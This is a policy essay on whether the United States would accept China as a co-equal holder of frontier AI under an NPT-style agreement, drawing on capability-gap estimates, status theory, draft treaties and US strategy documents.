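# Would the United States Accept China as an Equal Holder of Frontier AI?

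## Why an AI agreement would need an answer about China

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence. Some researchers and commentators want governments to control the most dangerous systems by international agreement, and several of them use the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, as their model. Such an agreement would divide states into those that may have the technology and those that may not, so it would have to place China in one group or the other.

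Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the capacity to build them. This standard shifts as systems improve, which makes it hard to write into a rule, so regulators have looked for something they can measure in advance. They have mostly settled on compute, the computing power used to train and run a model, which engineers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024) describes 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute as the emerging threshold above which governments want extra scrutiny. He explains that compute serves as a proxy because governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, or even released it.

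Compute also makes the nuclear comparison tempting. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have one to three firms, all in the United States or allied countries, whereas each sensitive good listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. In principle, a government that can count chips can find out who could train which models.

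Under the NPT, five states keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia (originally the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, all of which had tested a nuclear device before the treaty's cut-off date of 1 January 1967. The other members forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament. In an AI version, the holders would be the states that the agreement allowed to keep and develop frontier AI. The rest would stay below the frontier, or approach it only under inspection, and might receive chips, use of the holders' models or a share of the economic gains.

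If the agreement named the United States as the only holder, China would have to join the states that forgo frontier AI or stay outside. A government that can build the systems itself has little reason to give them up for access to someone else's. According to Belfield, a state that is threatened by a rival's AI project and cannot win the race can accept the rival's hegemony, negotiate, or threaten coercion, which might range from sanctions and espionage to blockades and military strikes. If China stayed outside, the agreement would also break down among its members, because states that had given up frontier AI could get from Chinese companies what they had promised not to build, and the United States would be observing conditions that its main competitor ignored.

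Work on how such agreements end supports the same conclusion. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a cap on training compute, like the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, and assumes that China signs alongside the NATO countries. Finke worries about a much weaker state outside the agreement. If that state gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members, Finke thinks, they could probably withdraw under the rule in treaty law that covers a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal because the fastest builder of a frontier data centre has needed only about that long. China would have much less ground to make up than the state Finke describes. If even a distant outsider could bring the agreement to an end, one would be unlikely to form without China, the second-placed power.

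One way a single-holder agreement could work is for Washington to deny China the means of building frontier systems. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 with a similar aim. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI further. Others think the controls need more time.

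### Three proposals and China's place in them

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called for an agreement with China in a 2026 opinion article in The New York Times and explained his thinking to The Wire China that May, shortly before a Trump–Xi summit. He had supported the chip controls in January 2023. Three years later he spent eight days in China on a book tour, had about thirty conversations about AI, and found that people brought up safety without his prompting. (His own translator warned him against reading too much into this, since the Communist Party had little will to do anything except accelerate.)

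Mallaby would manage the rivalry between the United States and China through deterrence and perhaps some bilateral limits, as in the Cold War, and the danger from criminals and terrorists through nonproliferation. Washington and Beijing would agree that each government reviews models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and that neither permits open weights, meaning model files that anyone can download and run. China would write the rules with the United States and have the same duties, and Mallaby would consider loosening the chip controls to get its agreement. Other countries would then sign, mainly because they have no chips and models of their own to fall back on. He says much less about what they would receive. Mallaby reports an objection from Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School, who doubts the nuclear analogy because a warhead is easy to tell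 from a power reactor, whereas the harmful and harmless uses of AI are hard to separate, so drafters would struggle to define what a treaty forbids.

Belfield uses the phrase "an NPT for AI", and he leaves China out. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to any state that did not meet the safeguards of a new international AI agency. Alongside it, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would train frontier models and might in time buy up most of the best chips. States that accepted the rules could import chips, and partners could use the models. Belfield considers including China in the agency but thinks exclusion more likely, because of general antagonism, Beijing's objections to the chip controls and fears of Chinese espionage. He calls a joint US–China project "neither feasible nor desirable". However,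 a country that came into compliance could buy chips again, and the allied partnership might one day negotiate monitoring with its adversaries, in what he tentatively calls a START for AI, after the arms reduction treaties between Washington and Moscow. Those treaties put the same limits on both sides, so even a design that initially excludes China may end up treating it as a counterpart.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, start from the view that neither superpower will tolerate falling far behind the other. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) because satellites would spot the site and China would not wait for the result. They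 expect a standoff instead, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each superpower can sabotage the other's most threatening projects through insiders, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres, so neither dares to seek a monopoly.

Hendrycks and colleagues see nonproliferation as something the great powers impose on "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorists and small pariah states. They hope that if Washington guards its advanced chips like fissile material, Beijing will do the same. This gives China much of a holder's position, though no document grants it. They think the standoff needs only a shared understanding of the situation, not a lengthy treaty negotiation. Yet they also want more officers checking that chips licensed for countries such as Singapore do not end up in China. They treat China as a power that the United States must reckon with, but not as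 one with rights.

### How far behind China is

The proposals make different assumptions about how close China has come, and the estimates vary a good deal. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In data through December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

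Estimates of the lag for open-weight models in 2026 are lower. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones, which are available only through the developer's own service, by four months on average since January. The difference was 8 points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that the best open model it covers, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is 3.4 months behind. Its estimate for recent models in general is roughly 2 to 3.5 months, down from nearly ten in December 2024.

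The lag looks somewhat longer in hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A model that trails by months can still do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3, a newer version of GLM-5.2, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before the fixes had reached users.

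China has far less compute than the United States. Asia Times (2026) quotes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China's output of AI chips would be 1–4% of American production in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. The institute expected no Huawei chip to match Nvidia's H200 before the last quarter of 2027. These figures describe annual production, but the stock of chips in use would matter more to an agreement. Chinese companies also run American chips, some of them smuggled, so China's share of working compute must be larger than its share of output. How much larger depends on imports, and American policy on those has changed. The institute was writing about a decision to let China buy the H200, which it thought would allow Chinese laboratories to match the best American supercomputers at about 50% higher cost.

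The model figures differ partly because they compare different sets of models. An open-weight estimate compares open models with closed ones, whatever their nationality. This roughly approximates the gap between the countries because the best open models are Chinese. But Alibaba did not release the weights of its Qwen3-Max, and American firms publish open models too, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Outsiders also cannot score models that a laboratory has built but not released. If American companies hold back more of their best work than Chinese companies do, the true gap is wider than the public one.

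The measured gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. A likely reason is that developers can tune a model, on purpose or by accident, to questions they have seen. The AI safety research programme SPAR (2026) found that the gap varies almost fivefold with the metric. It also found that laboratories' own scores run 5 percentage points above independent ones, but by about the same amount in both countries, so this inflation should have little effect on the gap between them.

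Stanford University's AI Index measures the gap in performance rather than time and puts it at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). A small difference in score can mean many months when progress is slow and very few when it is fast. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Qwen3-Max 145 points, with an uncertainty range of 140 to 153, which includes the 152 it gives OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about three months later.

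The compute used to train a model doesn't reliably indicate how capable it is. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 3, and that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴, roughly an eightieth as much, to train Kimi K2 Thinking. The Chinese model came out nearly nine months later and scored higher, 145 against 139. An agreement that identified frontier systems by a training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed it.

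Which proposal looks sensible depends largely on which measure one trusts. Belfield can leave China out because he looks at the chip supply and thinks a Chinese replacement for it is years away, if not decades. Mallaby looks at the models, sees that China's lag by six months, and concludes that the controls have not stopped China from getting powerful AI. His colleague Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls at the National Security Council, answers that the shortage of chips will hurt more as frontier models need more compute, and that the American lead will grow. The 2026 figures for open-weight models do not show the lead growing, but they cannot rule it out. They also leave out how many chips each country has to run its models on, so China could match American models on every benchmark and still have far less AI in use. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that a country's power will depend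 on this number of chips as well as on how good its models are.

China's capability is still not in serious doubt. It has frontier AI, or something very like it a few months after the United States does, and American officials can admit this without conceding anything. Making China a holder, however, would require the United States to accept, in a text that also governs its own conduct, that China may keep and develop these systems while other countries, including American allies, may not. It is unclear whether Washington would recognize that right in writing.

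## What it would mean to recognise China as a co-equal

When one government recognises another's status, it accepts that status and commits to act accordingly. The United States recognised the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China in 1979, so an AI agreement would not have to settle that. It would add recognition of China's rank as a holder of frontier AI. China would be co-equal with the United States if both had the same rights and duties, even if American systems stayed better.

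In debates about AI, people use "recognition" to mean at least five acts, which confer very different amounts of status. Some would require Washington to give up almost nothing, and a later president could quickly undo them.

### Five acts, from weakest to strongest

The weakest form of recognition is to say that China is an AI power. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge that China is level in AI models with a bloc they call the G7+, but that the G7+ dominates semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. An American official who repeated the finding about models in a speech would give up only a talking point, and the next president could repeat the finding about chips instead.

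Negotiating with China as the main counterpart goes further, because it singles China out from every other country. Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko, political scientists who study how China and Russia pursue status, write in their 2010 policy brief *Prestige Matters* that summits and strategic dialogues can "symbolize that states are political equals". Washington already does some of this. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a September agreement to hold regular talks, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders even agreed on a common name for the technology. By going to Beijing first, Washington stops pretending that China is just another country to bring into line, and its allies can see that they come second. But a dialogue continues only if both sides keep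 attending, and a later president could end it by not scheduling the next meeting.

A treaty can also contain a rule that China happens to satisfy. The NPT's 1967 cut-off date worked this way, and an AI agreement could use a past training run instead. Washington would then give up any claim, under that agreement, that China should forgo frontier AI, and would find it awkward to keep asking other governments to deny China the chips. A president who changed course could not demote China by announcing that it had fallen behind, because the rule would refer to a past event. The president would have to leave the treaty, which usually requires notice, or get the other members to amend it. Finke recommends a four-month notice period for an AI agreement and cites a sample of 86 agreements, most of which have a longer one.

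Identical duties and decision rights are a bigger step, since they would apply inside the United States. American companies would work under the same limits as Chinese ones, and Chinese officials would vote on the rules and perhaps inspect data centres in Virginia. Washington would give up its freedom to act alone on whatever the agreement covered. A later president could withdraw, but could not erase what Chinese inspectors had learned or recover the time American laboratories had lost by holding back.

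The strongest act is to declare that the two countries are equals in AI. It comes last because of what it means. In law it might carry less weight than anything in a treaty, and a later president could disown a joint statement in one sentence. But a president who accepts identical duties can still describe them at home as necessary for verification, and one who accepts a date rule can call it a matter of historical record. Nobody can explain away a declaration of equality like that, because Washington would be giving up its claim to a higher rank. A president who later withdrew the declaration would also offend Beijing more than one who had never made it.

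Washington could recognise China as a co-equal without approving of its government. Arms control, too, is useful mainly between governments that dislike each other. Larson and Shevchenko advise the United States to grant China and Russia status without demanding democratic reforms in return. They think the Clinton administration was wrong in the 1990s to tie admission to bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the G7 to progress towards liberal democracy and free markets.

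Recognition also differs from parity, which is rough equality of measured capability. Analysts' assessments of parity may change with the next model release, but a government can recognise another as an equal for decades even when their power is very unequal. Britain, for example, has the same standing under the NPT as the United States, though it has only a small fraction as many warheads.

### Why Beijing might want it and Washington might refuse

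Social identity theory offers one explanation for why a government would care about a status that brings it no chips. According to this psychological theory, people want their groups to be both distinctive and well regarded. Larson and Shevchenko (2010) apply it to countries in *Status Seekers*, where it predicts that China will want to regain the great-power standing it lost in the "century of humiliation" that began with the Opium War of 1839–42. China lost prestige again in the 1990s, after the Tiananmen Square repression. In their book *Quest for Status*, Larson and Shevchenko argue that both China and Russia seek recognition from other countries to validate their idea of themselves. If this is right, a Chinese leader might accept fewer chips in exchange for visible equality, and might turn down generous terms that came with a lower rank.

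Michelle Murray, who teaches international relations at Bard College, discusses her book in a public conversation, Carnegie Council's *The Struggle for Recognition in International Relations, with Michelle Murray* (2019). She argues that no state can give itself status, because status depends on how other states respond. By that reasoning, China would need Washington to recognise it as a co-equal. A rising power cannot know in advance how others will respond, so it acquires whatever marks a great power at the time, such as battleships around 1900 or aircraft carriers today. (The largest AI models could easily become such a mark.) These acquisitions alarm the established power. In Murray's account, how it interprets them depends on whether it recognises the rising power. A recognised state seems to have a right to its fleet and to a say in the rules, while an unrecognised one that does the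 same things looks like a threat to contain.

Murray's main evidence is how differently Britain treated the United States and Germany at the turn of the twentieth century, when both were building battle fleets. The American fleet directly challenged British interests in the Western Hemisphere, and Murray, citing the political scientist Dale Copeland from memory, puts American territorial gains in the period at seven or eight times Germany's. Britain nevertheless recognised the United States, refused to mediate on Spain's behalf in the war of 1898, and gave way over the Panama Canal, while treating every German battleship as a danger. Murray thinks the difference lay in a story about a shared Anglo-Saxon identity, which British and American diplomats took up during the Venezuelan crisis of 1895 and which made their disputes seem negotiable.

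Geography is a simpler explanation. The German fleet sat across the North Sea and could threaten Britain itself, and Britain could not confront everyone at once. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right. But Murray's explains why the British came to see American expansion as legitimate rather than merely tolerating it, which a count of ships does not.

If recognition can bring peace, refusing it looks like a wasted opportunity. *Prestige Matters*, by Larson and Shevchenko, gives the example of Russia after September 2001. Vladimir Putin shared intelligence, let American planes cross Russian airspace, accepted American bases in Central Asia and closed Russian bases in Cuba and Vietnam. The Bush administration would not treat Russia as a partner, let alone an equal. It invaded Iraq without consulting Moscow, and Congress left in place a Cold War restriction on Russian trade.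 The partnership faded, and in 2008 Russian troops entered Georgia. Larson and Shevchenko credit the Obama administration's more respectful tone with improving cooperation over Iran and supply flights to Afghanistan. They wrote in 2010, before Russia annexed Crimea and invaded the rest of Ukraine. Those later actions may mean that respect came too late, or that Russia wanted things respect could not provide.

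A rival may still have reasons to withhold recognition and accept the consequences. In Murray's theory, recognition gives the other side's power a legitimacy it lacked before, along with a share in writing the rules. It may also require the established power to change its view of itself. Murray calls this the hardest obstacle in the American case, since Americans have long seen their country as the indispensable one and would have to accept that it is "not the sole arbiter of the system". She doesn't count the old policy of engagement with China as recognition, because it aimed to teach China the rules of a US-led order.

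Murray also sees little basis for a shared identity between the two countries. In 2019 she said that climate change might once have provided some, as a common fate. Fear of superintelligence could in principle do the same. But she adds that leaders cannot create a story of common fate unless part of the public already believes it.

Scholars do not fully agree on what status is. *The Status of Status in World Politics*, a review of four books including Murray's, finds that the usual definition hides a contradiction between standing (a place in a ranking) and membership (admission to a group). In the case of AI, Washington could admit China to the group of frontier AI holders and still insist on ranking first within it. The United States would give up less by admitting China than by sharing first place, since a group can take another member. But if Americans value being first for its own sake,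 sharing first place is a loss to them even when nothing else changes.

### What the fullest draft would give China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete draft of an agreement of this kind, with fifteen articles and commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Scher and colleagues want a halt that might last decades. They include China out of necessity, because they estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

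Article IV would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any run above 10²³ FLOP that further trains a model made before the agreement. Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to report it and wait for approval. These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and sixteen Nvidia H100 chips could reach 10²² in about a week. The United States and China would control the agreement, but strictly speaking it would not make them holders of frontier AI, because they would have to stop developing it along with everyone else.

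The United States and China would be the only initial members of an Executive Council, which would approve inspections of suspected sites, appoint the head of a technical body, set policy and adopt the budget. The council would act by consensus, so either government could block a proposal. Each would also have a veto over the technical body. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

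Other states can join the agreement fairly easily, but the draft contains no procedure for getting a seat on the council. Scher and colleagues leave that to negotiation and expect the outcome to depend on what each country brings. The council may invite other states into its discussions and show them sensitive information. It must consider their proposed amendments but need not adopt them, whereas an amendment that Washington and Beijing agree on takes effect for everybody. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would declare itself bound by the agreement without being a party to it, as it does with the NPT.

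The equality is most concrete in the rule for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be there in person and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. A laboratory in Ohio would therefore need a Chinese official's signature for a run that sixteen chips could finish in days, and a laboratory in Shenzhen would need an American official's. A laboratory in Paris would need both signatures, but neither France nor any other country would have the same power over anyone else's runs.

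Equal vetoes would also let either country protect itself after breaking the rules. An inspection of a suspected site needs the council's consensus, so China could block one in China. It could also block a finding that it had violated the agreement, because the relevant article doesn't require the accused member to abstain. To compensate, the draft has both governments run their own verification and requires the technical body to share everything it learns with them. Article XII also allows any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project to take "protective actions" against it, including cyberattacks and military strikes. The other parties agree in advance not to treat proportionate actions as aggression. Each superpower would therefore accept in writing that the other may, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. This would come close to writing into law the standoff that Hendrycks,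 Schmidt and Wang expect.

A president who wanted to withdraw from the agreement would have to give twelve months' notice. During that year, the United States would have to destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or move them abroad to a place the council approved. It is hard to imagine an American president meeting these conditions, or anyone forcing a nuclear power to meet them. Scher and colleagues say they found little precedent for conditions this harsh, and they concede that withdrawal is a problem in practice. They mention switches that would let each side disable the other's chips, but leave these out of the agreement's text.

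The paper's introduction lists among the costs that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". This partly overstates the loss, because the agreement would roughly freeze the gap between the two countries. Companies could keep using existing models, and the best of those are American. China could not train models that surpass them, because its new training runs would fall under the same limits and the draft also restricts research into better algorithms. The draft's articles on chips require counting and monitoring but set no national totals, so the United States would also keep far more computing power for running its models. It would lose the ability to extend its lead, which may be most of the lead's value in a fast-moving field.

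The preamble does not declare the two countries equal. Scher and colleagues base China's seat on "underlying geopolitical realities", meaning that no agreement would work without China. In terms of the five acts, China gets equal duties and equal decision rights, but no statement about its rank. An appendix sketches how the two governments might work up to this through a joint statement by their leaders, secure channels and yearly confidential disclosures, with binding limits only at a third stage. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

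### Equal rules for unequal countries

The draft shows that "equal" can refer to capability, limits or rights, and that a country can be equal in one without being equal in the others. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the United States has 5 units of compute, China has 1, and negotiators are considering four rules.

| Rule | Effect on the United States | Effect on China | Same rule for both? | Compute if both build to the limit |
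|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 5 units each | No further growth | Room to grow fivefold | Yes | 5 and 5 |
| Ceiling of 1 unit each | Loss of 4 units | No further growth | Yes | 1 and 1 |
| Frozen ratio of 5 to 1 | A permanent lead | A permanent second place | No | Always 5 to 1 |
| One cap on every training run | Smaller runs, no limit on total compute | Smaller runs, no limit on total compute | Yes | No fixed total |

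A ceiling of 5 units would formally treat both countries equally, but it would change nothing on the day it was signed. An American negotiator could tell the Senate that the US lead was safe for as long as China had trouble making chips. If Washington kept its export controls, China would have a right to 5 units but no means of getting them, so Beijing would presumably ask for the chips as part of the deal. If China got them, the two countries would eventually reach parity.

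A ceiling of 1 sets the same limit for both countries and produces parity at once, so nobody could present it as preserving the American lead. To comply, the United States must scrap four-fifths of its compute, while China scraps nothing.

The frozen ratio is openly unequal, and an American negotiator would find it the easiest to defend. If the agreement let both sides grow in proportion, to 10 units and 2, the gap would widen from 4 units to 8. If it instead fixed the totals where they stood, each country would have the same compute on the first day as it would under the ceiling of 5. A government that cares about status would still see a large difference, because the ratio permanently denies it the right to catch up that the ceiling grants. The theories of Murray and of Larson and Shevchenko therefore predict that Beijing would fight the ratio much harder than its immediate effect would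 justify.

The cap on each run leaves the most room for both sides to claim success. Suppose no run may use more compute than one unit can provide in a month. China can then complete one such run a month and the United States five, or the United States can do one and spend the rest of its compute on serving customers. Both countries obey the same rule and can train equally large models, so Beijing can call them equals, while an American negotiator can point out that the United States still has five times the compute. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, similarly capped each underground nuclear test at 150 kilotons without limiting the number of tests. Their own limits on training work the same way.

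A cap of this kind also leaves room to compete on algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes caps on total operations from caps on hardware, which researchers can partly get round by running their machines for longer. It concludes that neither alone is likely to slow the discovery of better algorithms dramatically. Under an equal cap, the United States might still pull ahead without breaking any rule, because it has more compute for experiments, and China might do so if it had better ideas.

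There is also a security argument for keeping the gap. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower initially makes 81% of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas, so it slows when the leader stops and needs 12 months to catch up by cheating. If it has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The inputs are illustrative, and several come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence until that year.

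On these numbers, a ceiling of 5 would become harder to police as China approached it, so an American could argue for a permanent gap without appealing to rank. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably reply that the United States, with five times the compute, is the country whose cheating would do the most damage. Gan calculates how long the leader would have to respond to a secret advance by the follower, but assumes the follower would have 12 months to respond to one by the leader. Gan also notes that the leader's breakout could be the one that comes too fast.

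American critics also doubt that both governments would comply equally with the same rules. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) argues that AI regulation would disproportionately hurt the United States. In its view, China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements and using its power to escape enforcement, while its partners enforce treaties as law. If that carried over to AI, an identical cap on both countries would in practice bind only the United States. Trade rules are a poor guide to a regime with inspectors on site where the chips are, but the objection fully applies wherever China can veto an inspection.

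### Two hard cases

Suppose a treaty names no countries but gives special rights to any state where a company completed a training run of a certain size before a certain date. Whether China qualifies depends on the size chosen. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking fell far short of, might admit only the United States. A threshold of 10²⁴ would also admit China and any other country whose companies had reached it. The drafters would know this, so the neutral wording would conceal a decision they had already made about China. If China qualified, the United States would have recognised it as a holder, because Washington would have agreed to let China's status affect its own conduct. China would be co-equal only if the rest of the treaty gave both countries the same duties and votes. An American president could truthfully say that the text never calls China an equal,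 which may be the main attraction of such a rule.

A treaty could name both countries but give them different limits, as the frozen ratio would. Being named would make China a member and a recognised holder of frontier AI, but its lower limit would keep it from being a co-equal one. Equal votes on a council would soften that inequality but not remove it.

But the party with the heavier duties is not always the weaker one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scenario in which an American company automates nearly all remote work while the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war, and the two governments agree that China may verify that American development is moving slowly. The United States is subject to most of the monitoring because it has most of the compute, and China might receive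 older models or a share of the economic gains. The two countries are not co-equals under this agreement, since China has greater inspection rights and the United States has greater capability, but each government could tell its own public that it had come out ahead.

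## Whether American dominance leaves room for an equal

A president who gave China the same rights as the United States would have to reconcile the agreement with aims that the government has already put in writing. The bluntest are in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House released that July under the names of Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, David Sacks, his AI adviser, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. In the introduction, they place the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They compare it to the space race, which they say America won, and expect whoever has the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The introduction does not name the rival, though Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, took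 it to be China.

In a quotation before the table of contents, Donald Trump calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He is speaking of technology in general, with AI as his example, so his goal is broader and vaguer than a lead in AI. Secretary of State Rubio, who would normally oversee the negotiation of a treaty with China, was more definite in the White House (2025) press release. He said that winning the AI race is "non-negotiable" and that the world must continue to run on American technology.

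One heading is about countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, but most of the passage under it concerns the bodies themselves. The White House lists the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and others, and objects that too many of their efforts have favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct at odds with American values. It mentions Chinese companies only at the end, for trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. American diplomats are to argue for rules that promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence". That is hard to reconcile with a council on which China holds a veto, and it may be a bigger obstacle to co-equality than the line about dominance. But the passage concerns bodies in which many countries take part. It contains no instructions for an agreement between two governments, where Washington would also have a veto.

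The plan addresses China's capabilities in its pages on chips. The officials want to deny "foreign adversaries" advanced computing power by checking where chips are, extending export controls to the components of chipmaking machines, and getting allies to do the same. They do not seem to expect this to work for long. A little later they say the government should test American models for dangerous abilities because the risks in those models are probably "a preview" of what adversaries will have in the near future.

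### Two strategies that disclaim domination

The administration sounds quite different in the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), released on 4 December. The strategy criticizes earlier foreign policy elites for wanting to dominate the whole world permanently, and rejects "the ill-fated concept of global domination" for the United States. It promises to stop others from dominating, but does not promise to curtail the influence of every great power, since large, rich and strong nations will always have more influence. It describes economic relations with China as now being between "near-peers", and cites the Declaration of Independence on the "separate and equal station" to which all nations are entitled.

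The White House uses that last phrase to argue against meddling in other countries' affairs. Equality in this sense belongs to every sovereign state, including small ones such as Fiji, so it gives China no special standing. Elsewhere in the strategy, the White House lists among America's vital interests that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, "drive the world forward". It wants all countries to face a choice between "an American-led world" and a parallel one under the influence of distant powers. It also holds that American economic and technological preeminence is the surest way to prevent a large war, which implies that giving up the lead would make war more likely.

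The *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), from the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, goes furthest towards accepting China. It calls China the most powerful state relative to the United States since the nineteenth century. It says the American goal is to prevent China or anyone else from dominating the United States and its allies, "not to dominate China; nor is it to strangle or humiliate them". It says a "decent peace" is possible on terms that favour Americans but that China can live with, and it calls for more contact with the Chinese military to support strategic stability, meaning that rivals have little reason to strike first. According to CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*, American officials had privately given Chinese officials similar reassurances, but recent public strategies had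 not included them. Publishing them is a bigger step because American voters and senators can read them.

Still, the department wants a *favourable* balance of power, and it is writing about armed force in the Indo-Pacific, not AI. One can reconcile the three documents by distinguishing between dominating a technology and dominating a country. This works for most technologies, but less well for one that, in Trump's words in the Action Plan, could "reshape the global balance of power". If he is right, a country with unchallenged dominance in AI would be able to dominate other countries whether or not it meant to, and Beijing could take little comfort from its defence officials' reassurances.

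The United States wanted a technological lead before Trump's second term. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), Joe Biden's adviser described an earlier "sliding scale" policy of staying only a couple of generations ahead of competitors, which he thought was no longer enough. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said in September, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The first big round of chip controls on China followed in October. Sullivan's sentence was about chips more than AI as a whole, and he spoke of leadership and advantage, while Trump's officials speak of dominance. But he too called leadership in computing, including AI, a national security imperative.

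### Lead, denial and primacy

American officials talk of dominance to describe at least three aims: being ahead of everyone else, keeping others from the frontier, and primacy, meaning that other countries accept American leadership.

Sullivan's speech supports the first of these, as do the Action Plan's statement that America must have the world's most powerful AI systems and the National Security Strategy's goal of remaining the most technologically advanced country. But leading can mean being first or being far ahead. The sliding scale was mostly meant to keep the United States first, with a margin for safety. Sullivan wanted the country to be far ahead, and any limit that slows the United States works against anyone who wants the largest possible lead.

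The case for reading American dominance as denying China frontier AI rests on the Action Plan's pages about chips. The defence strategy is hard to reconcile with that reading, because a Chinese official would probably describe a successful chip blockade as strangling.

Primacy depends on what others think as well as on what they can do. Even a lead that nobody can challenge goes unquestioned only if other governments choose not to question it. Trump's phrase and Rubio's wish for a world that runs on American technology therefore both cover more than capability. The White House also hopes to make American AI the "gold standard" worldwide, and it encourages companies to publish open-weight models partly because these could become global standards. The American-led world of the National Security Strategy is consistent with this broader kind of primacy, although the same document's rejection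 of global domination is not.

A government that wants only a lead can let China hold frontier AI and even give it an equal vote. A government set on denial cannot accept China as a holder on any terms. One that wants primacy would reject a declaration of equality but might tolerate a neutral rule that China happens to satisfy, because such a rule does not mention rank.

### Which aim the chip rules fit

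Four days after releasing the National Security Strategy, Trump announced that Nvidia could ship its H200 chips to China. According to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the chips would first come to the United States for laboratory tests and presumably incur a 25% tariff on entry. The legal change came in January with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department. The bureau now considers each licence application for such chips on its merits, instead of presuming that it will refuse.

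An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order and that the buyer will keep out unauthorised remote users. Shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

This rule looks more like a return to the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned than a policy of denial. It lets China buy good chips as long as Americans have better ones, and more of them. The limit of one chip in China for every two in America also resembles the fixed ratio that negotiators might write into a treaty, but Washington set it alone, can change it alone, and applied it to sales of particular products rather than to each country's total compute.

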